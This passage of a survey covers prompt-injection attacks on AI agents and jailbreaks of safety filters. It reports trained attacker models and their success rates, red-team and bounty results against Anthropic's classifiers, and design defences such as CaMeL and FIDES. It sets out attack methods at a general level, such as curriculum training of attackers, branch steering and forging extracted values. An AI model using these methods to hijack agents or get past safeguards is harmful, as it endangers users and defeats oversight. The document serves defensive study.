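In September 2026, a university team trained an attacker with only 4 billion parameters against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two models related to Sol (Yin, Jin and colleagues, *Climbing the Hill*, 2026). The team had only black-box access to the two models. They trained the attacker only on the GitHub cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases in which an agent shops, works on GitHub or does everyday chores.

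When they trained the attacker directly against Luna or Terra, it never succeeded. Such an attacker learns by comparing its own attempts. It writes a group of $K$ texts for the same task, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that worked. If every text in the group fails, there is nothing to compare and the attacker learns nothing. If each text works with probability $s$, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

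$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With ten texts per group, about 40% of groups are useful for training if the success rate is 5%, but only 0.1% are useful if it is one in 10,000. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

Their solution was a curriculum, in which the attacker trains on an easier target before a harder one. The choice of first target made a large difference. An attacker that started with GPT-4o-mini succeeded against Luna in only 1.4% of test cases, while one that started with GPT-5-nano succeeded in 87.5%. A test case counted as a success if at least one of ten texts worked.

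An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and then directly on Terra had a success rate of 1.6% against Terra, but training it on Luna in between raised the rate to 45.0%. The training on Terra also raised the attacker's success rate against Luna to 93.8%. Measured per text, the final rates were 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Before each stage, the researchers checked which candidate targets the current attacker could sometimes beat and chose the most robust of them.

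The final attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against:

| Target | Success per text | Success within ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

SecOPD is a training method designed to make models resist adaptive prompt injection. AgentDyn's standard attack text worked 3.6% of the time on the model trained with SecOPD and never on the other five models. Before the attacker was trained, it almost never succeeded against any of the six.

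Some of what the attacker learned was specific to its training tasks. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten texts in 80.0% of the GitHub cases but only 15.0% of the shopping cases. The skill still carried over to AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used. There, an attacker trained on Luna succeeded against it in 72.5% of cases, and one trained on Terra succeeded against it in 29.9%.

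### More attacks or more kinds of attack

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks had ended up easier to hijack. His article was based on a study, He and colleagues' *PIPETTE*. The result differs from what a developer might expect, which is that an attacker with more successes would provide better training material.

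They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The totals against Llama-3.1-8B were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671.

The researchers then retrained each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct actions. They tested the retrained models with three new attacks. One was a fixed set of texts that imitate the formatting of a conversation, and the other two were automated searches that tried up to about 250 times per case. The table gives the number of test cases, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for a third collection, which He and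 colleagues gathered with their own attacker.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's smaller one in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences came to only one or two test cases. The researchers had also chosen the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Because the comparison is between two sizes of collection, it does not show that adversarial training makes agents weaker than no training. PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models and produced the most robust agents, so large collections are not necessarily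 harmful.

He and colleagues think the difference lies partly in variety. Both older attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these track only wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent might therefore train on thousands of versions of the same trick.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for finding new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another language model then judges how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, giving a score $E$ between 0 and 1. If $v$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the extra reward is

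$$v(1-E).$$

An attack earns almost no extra reward unless it both succeeds and uses a new strategy, rather than new wording for a familiar one.

By this measure, RL-Hammer's and PISmith's collections soon stopped adding anything new, while PIPETTE's kept improving. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because language models do the scoring and the collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled the attacks.

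In the table, training by imitation prevented more hijackings but made the agents less useful. With PIPETTE's attacks, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 40.2% to 29.9%. He and colleagues therefore developed a training method that teaches the agent to check whether a tool's output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

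This method also uses the developer's knowledge of which text is planted. During training, the software calculates the probability of each token in the agent's output twice, once after a note to ignore the planted text and once after a note to obey it. It rewards tokens that are more likely after the note to ignore the text. This identifies which part of the output went wrong, which a single score for the whole task cannot do. With this training, the Llama model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model.

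### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. They may test a model alone or with other safeguards, such as classifiers, so a low rate of successful attacks does not necessarily mean that training has made the model robust. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined techniques already known to work. 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded when it had improved safeguards.

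Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and repeated attempts succeeded far more often.

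VentureBeat reports that, according to the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% rate is much higher than the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, probably because the test was harder. On the newer test, the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.8, at 50.7%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is good for those scenarios and that attacker. But Yin and colleagues also measured a success rate of zero against Luna and Terra with direct training, before a better attacker succeeded against both.

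OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it had attacked, including GPT-5.5.

### Whether robustness carries over

There is good evidence that trained models also resist attacks they did not train on. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on coding tasks, which its injection training had left out. He et al. trained their agents on AgentDyn and tested them on other benchmarks, where fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. After the training, their two attack searches succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 difficult cases across three models. One of these models was GPT-OSS-20B, on which one of the searches had reached 92.5% before the training.

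A stronger attacker can change these results. Yin et al. and He et al. both attacked a version of Qwen3.6-27B defended with SecOPD. The better of He's two searches succeeded in 30% of cases, while Yin's attacker, which had never trained on that model, reached 87.1% within ten texts. The test cases differed, which may explain some of the gap. But He's searches relied on small language models that had no special training for the task and were not told how PIPETTE works. The low attack success rates against PIPETTE might therefore rise with an attacker like Yin's.

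OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for direct injections against Sol, whereas Yin and colleagues planted text in what Luna and Terra read, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The models differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker. But that attacker beat models from several companies without having been trained against them, which suggests that those models share weaknesses their developers' training has not removed.

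Developers also stop training a model when they release it, while attackers can continue training. Yin and colleagues further trained their Terra-trained attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its success rate within ten texts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3 and reported that it resisted prompt injection better. The same attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases without any training on the new version.

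## Filters that block dangerous requests

A company that runs a released model on its own servers can check every request and reply and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These measures matter most against jailbreaks. Companies worry above all about a customer with little expertise who wants a model's help to make a weapon or break into computer systems.

### Layers around a hosted model

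When a customer sends a request, an input classifier scores it, and the company's software can block it before the model replies. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. While the model writes, an output classifier scores the text so far, and the software can cut the reply off. Staff can later search the records for accounts that keep setting off the classifiers, and ban them. If someone finds a jailbreak that gets past these defenses, the company can retrain the classifiers with examples of it.

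Monitoring and retraining depend on keeping records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that the company keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. The company admits that this policy is a real disadvantage with customers. With an open-weight model, the developer has no records to search and no accounts to close, and anyone who runs the model can leave the classifiers out.

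### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across many questions. Someone without expertise needs detailed help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a trick that works on one question and fails on the next is of limited use to them.

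The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for the categories on both lists. Software then translates these, rewords them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks to produce more examples. The researchers trained the classifiers on all of these and on harmless material from other sources. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

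The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because customers expect to see the answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Let $y$ be 1 if a reply of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $t_{1:k}$ be its first $k$ tokens. The main part of the training penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big),$$

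where $\ell$ grows as the estimate $p$ moves away from the right answer. The classifier therefore learns to predict from the opening of a reply how the rest will turn out. In use, the software stops the reply as soon as $p$ exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops harmful replies earlier but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, told them how it was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product.

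By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful tester got six answers. Sharma and colleagues use this result in a simplified model of a project with $N$ steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. A real attacker could retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere, so the real chance is probably higher.

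The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computing and gave it many more examples of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing.

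The 3,000 hours of testing were done on a prototype, which withstood human attackers but refused nearly half of all requests. These results come from the practical version, which had faced only automated tests.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a filter meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The test had eight questions, and the 339 people who got past at least one together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

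The participants had an advantage over real criminals, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A criminal would have to find out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

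Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests. It therefore catches 95 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it only declines to answer, one harmless request in a thousand fails, which most customers would tolerate. Having staff investigate 10,000 alarms a day would be expensive. Closing an account after every alarm would punish about a hundred honest customers for each attacker.

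The company could send the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier catches 95% of the attacks it receives and flags 1% of the harmless requests, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so nearly half of the alarms are real. The company now misses five more attacks, but it can make up for this by having the fast classifier flag more requests, since a false alarm there only leads to another check. If the fast classifier flags 99% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, and the slow one catches 96% of the attacks it receives, the company again stops 95 attacks, with about 5,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. It runs the slow classifier on only a twentieth of its traffic.

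Counting alarms per account also helps distinguish attackers from ordinary customers. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 20 harmless requests in a day has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting off three alarms, while someone who sends 20 attacks would set off about 19. In practice, some customers set off false alarms repeatedly. A chemistry teacher asks about chemistry all the time, and Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers made more mistakes on that subject. Banning people for repeated alarms therefore risks banning those whose honest work resembles an attack.

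### The successor of January 2026

Anthropic's newer filters use a second stage in this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tested the original design further, and testers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. One weakness was that the output classifier scored replies without the requests they answered, and some replies look harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it.

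In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe, which computes a score from numbers that the model produces anyway as it writes. It adds almost no cost. When the probe's score is high enough, the software also runs the exchange classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers also trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not end a harmless reply.

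The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
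| Original, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic for a further check. At 10 million requests a day, there would be 550,000 extra checks and 5,000 refusals, close to the second version of the example above.

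Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests. The 87% is measured against the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. In the newer figures, the original design refused only 0.073% of harmless requests, and both intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one. The redesign's clearest benefit is therefore how little computing it adds.

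The evidence that it is also more secure is encouraging but limited. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

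Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks of the original design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

### How long an expert needs

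A defender can also measure a filter by how long an expert takes to beat it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert found a universal jailbreak for the older model in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one for the newer model took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

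Not all models and subjects had improved this much. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that defences took five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. More capable models were hardly more robust, and the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

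In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that the institute later took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

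Claude Fable 5 may have done better. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, after the institute, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. The company expects that somebody will eventually find one.

In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tried a set of common attacks on several models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already fixed the attacks reported before launch, which may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Common attacks are also easier to stop than those an expert designs for one system.

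### Repairing a filter after a break

If a company can repair its filter quickly, a jailbreak that took days to find may work only briefly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one repair. Three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model because researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, when the government lifted the restriction, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases.

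The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Each repair can add false alarms, unless the company later finds a more precise rule. Anthropic did so for biology. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier, then rewrote the constitution to allow specific harmless uses.

Repairs to safeguards also need testing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after they were broken, but a configuration problem prevented the UK institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to Penligent, the institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

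### Harmless questions that add up to harm

A harmful project can consist of questions that are each harmless on their own. A man trying to track down a former partner might ask how property records work, which schools serve a certain district and when they close for the day. Parents and house buyers ask the same questions. If he asks them in separate conversations, a classifier that scores one conversation at a time has nothing to flag. A stricter threshold would mostly block parents and house buyers.

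A company that keeps records can look for patterns across an account's conversations. This fails if an attacker spreads the questions over several accounts, other companies' models and a search engine. When Anthropic had people attack its prototype, it gave them ten harmful questions to get answered. Some tried dividing their tasks up, and none of them got all ten answers. But a real attacker can decide what to ask.

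Splitting a project into separate requests takes knowledge. Someone who wants to make a weapon has to know what the parts of the work are, put the answers together, and notice any mistakes. This would be hard for the novices these filters are mainly meant to stop. It would be easier for an expert, or for a novice who uses a less capable model without safeguards to plan the work.

### The same question from a defender and an attacker

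According to Anthropic, the method that led to the suspension of Fable 5 was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers ask for this every day. If an intruder sends the same words, even a perfect filter could not tell the two apart from the words alone, so the company has to either refuse the programmer or help the intruder.

Anthropic's classifiers block such ambiguous requests, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches nothing dangerous, and Anthropic says the reported method got no further than that. Older and weaker models could find the same flaws. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic can also answer a request and monitor what follows. *Anthropic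 widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company's system sorts cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block.

The UK institute suggests that subjects with fewer innocent uses may be easier to defend without hindering useful work. This may help explain why protection against biological misuse has improved more than other protections. Requests about software flaws are often innocent, so a company can instead consider who is asking, as Anthropic did when it gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

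### What delay and detection are worth

A filter that an expert can beat in seven hours will not keep out a determined and skilled group, but it can still expose them. Anthropic's testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk vulnerability in the final design. A criminal who made even a small fraction that many from ordinary accounts would give the company many chances to notice. The company can also use the failed attempts to decide what to train its classifiers on.

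The UK institute bases its case for delay on the falling cost of building a model with any given ability. Eventually, people who use no safeguards will have models that can do what only the leading ones can do now. Until then, strong filters on the leading models give defenders time to use the new ability themselves and governments time to prepare. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". OpenAI makes a similar argument about GPT-5.6, which it says is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

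The same institute estimated in 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind closed ones. That is enough time for software owners to fix many of the flaws they know about, but preparing for a biological attack would probably take longer.

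## System designs that limit what a fooled agent can do

Training and filters do not stop every attack, so developers can also limit the damage a deceived agent can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps refunds to limit the loss if a lie works.

### Sources and sinks

Source-sink analysis helps developers decide where to put such limits. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to another company. An attacker needs both, so the developer looks for every path from a source to a sink and either closes it or adds a check. Some sinks are easy to miss, such as the automatically loaded image in EchoLeak.

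OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. It covers pages the agent opens in the Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. OpenAI gives no figures for how many leaks Safe Url misses. The check also does nothing against attacks that send no data out, such as planted text that biases a product recommendation.

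### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simpler test. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Taking away any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant could safely summarise a user's inbox, including messages from strangers, if it had no way to send messages, load images or show links. GitHub's official connector for AI agents failed the test because it could read comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish changes. A stranger's comment could therefore make an agent publish the private code.

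Companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which the data leaked. But users can recreate the problem by combining tools from different suppliers, one that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Willison points out that no supplier can prevent this.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

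- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records passes his test if it cannot send anything out, but it still breaks Meta's rule.

The rule permits a research assistant that visits any website and fills in forms, as long as its browser is not logged in to the user's accounts. It forbids an email assistant that reads spam, has access to the whole inbox and sends messages without approval, because a spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to a criminal. The developer could fix this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check messages to unfamiliar recipients. An agent's properties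 can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

Meta intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The research assistant could still report false claims from a website or send spam through a form. The agent that emails Bob the budget has all three properties, since it reads notes that an outsider can edit, opens company files and sends email. The rule therefore requires supervision, but the supervisor may still miss a wrong address.

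### Planning before reading

A developer can also restrict how untrusted text affects the agent's choice of actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns for doing this. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each pattern makes an agent more secure by limiting the tasks it can do.

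| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Put false data in the results, which the model does not read |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
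| Dual model | One model plans without reading outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier steps, but not the wording of the reply |

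For example, an agent that collects invoices could use map-reduce to have a separate model judge whether each file is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file might cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but they could not affect any other file.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. One model plans, and a second reads outside text. The planning model refers to that text only by a name, such as "address 1", and ordinary software fills in the real value when it calls a tool. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out that an attacker can still change the value. If the second model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes, planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model never sees the address, so it can't detect the substitution.

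### CaMeL and the budget for Bob

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that addresses this flaw. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first defence he has seen whose developers claim strong guarantees. CaMeL combines two models with an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

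First, a trusted model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails, files or web pages. For the request to find Bob's address in last week's notes and send him the budget, it might write:

```
notes = search_notes("last week's meeting")
address = ask_isolated_model("Find Bob's email address",
                             notes, answer_type=email_address)
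budget = open_file("project budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The interpreter then runs the program. At the second line, an isolated model with no tools reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.

The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. It labels the notes "untrusted" because several people can edit them. The address gets the same label because the isolated model took it from the notes.

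Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. In this example, the policy always allows searches and opening files, but allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. The interpreter therefore stops at the last line and asks the user to approve the address.

Suppose the outsider's text also includes an instruction to send him the payroll file. The attack fails because the program has no line that opens that file, and the isolated model cannot add one. Instructions to delete emails or forward the inbox fail for the same reason, however persuasive they are.

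The outsider may still fool the isolated model by telling it to use a different address for Bob, or just by writing a false address over the real one. Without a policy, the program would then run as planned and send the budget to the outsider. The policy shows the user the address first, so she can stop the attack if she notices that the address is wrong, but the attack still succeeds if she approves it without looking.

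The labels do not show whether an address is correct. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so the user has to approve it even when there is no attack. A policy that trusts everyone in her address book would remove the need for approval, but it would let the attack through if the outsider were listed there.

Another possible policy allows the program to send a file only to people who already have permission to read it. This would stop the outsider, and if Bob already had access to the budget, the program could send it to him without asking the user. But people often ask for a document because they do not have access to it, and the interpreter would then have to ask the user.

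### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this control-flow integrity. The agent's sequence of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If a call breaks a policy the developer has set, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user about it. These protections assume that the tools and interpreter work correctly, that the labels are right and that the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes a web page into the request, the trusted model reads any instructions planted there.

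The guarantee does not cover whether the isolated model's output is true. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, text planted in them can make the isolated model leave out a decision or invent one. The program still runs as planned, and the user gets a false summary.

An attacker can also influence which part of the program runs. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier if the notes say the manager has approved the invoice. The program contains both outcomes, so an attacker who plants a false note can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, because the payment was already in the plan.

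Sometimes the harmful action is the one the user requested. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file and an attacker has replaced that bill with a forgery, the agent reads the file and pays the forged bill. A policy can flag the payee because the name came from the file, but it would also flag every genuine payee whose name came from a file.

*SPA* (2026) points out that detailed policies provide security only if the developer has written a correct and complete one for each tool. A developer might restrict email but forget that calendar invitations also carry text to outsiders, so a program could leak private data through an invitation without any check. The CaMeL paper says that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden, and that the system has not fully solved prompt injection.

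### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older computer-security method that tracks how data moves through a program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the method more flexibly. Its integrity labels record whether data is trusted, and its confidentiality labels record who may read it.

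Anything the agent produces takes on the restrictions of all the data that went into it. If it combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. If $S(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, and the agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$S(z) = S(x) \cap S(y).$$

Only people who may read both of two files may read a summary of them. A confidentiality policy allows the agent to send $z$ to a group of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq S(z)$, where $S(z)$ is the set of people allowed to read $z$. An integrity policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Developers can apply the integrity rule to only part of an action, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

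CaMeL's trusted model writes the whole program in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time. FIDES normally hides untrusted data from the planning model, but the model can request it. After the model reads the data, FIDES treats all its decisions as untrusted, and the policies block many of its later actions.

To avoid this, FIDES can put a narrow question to an isolated model. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in her latest emails, the isolated model can be asked whether they request one and answer yes or no. That answer is unlikely to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on it, though an attacker could still cause the wrong answer.

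Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can prevent private data from flowing directly to people who are not allowed to read it. Their proof treats the model as deterministic and does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent opens one web page when a salary is above a certain figure and another when it is below, whoever runs the pages learns something about the salary. Twenty such choices could distinguish among about a million values ($2^{20}$). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this omission and argues that such leaks can be efficient.

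In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks and never against FIDES with them. The zero is stronger evidence than it would be for a filter, because the policies depend on where text came from, so rewording the attack does not help. However, the researchers labelled data as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used that part of it. A developer has to assign the labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

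The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same policy checks, but about 34 points fewer than an agent with no defence. The 8-point lead grew to 16 with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Completion fell most on the Banking and Slack tasks, partly because over 40% of them require the agent to read something before it can know what to do.

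### When one agent instructs another

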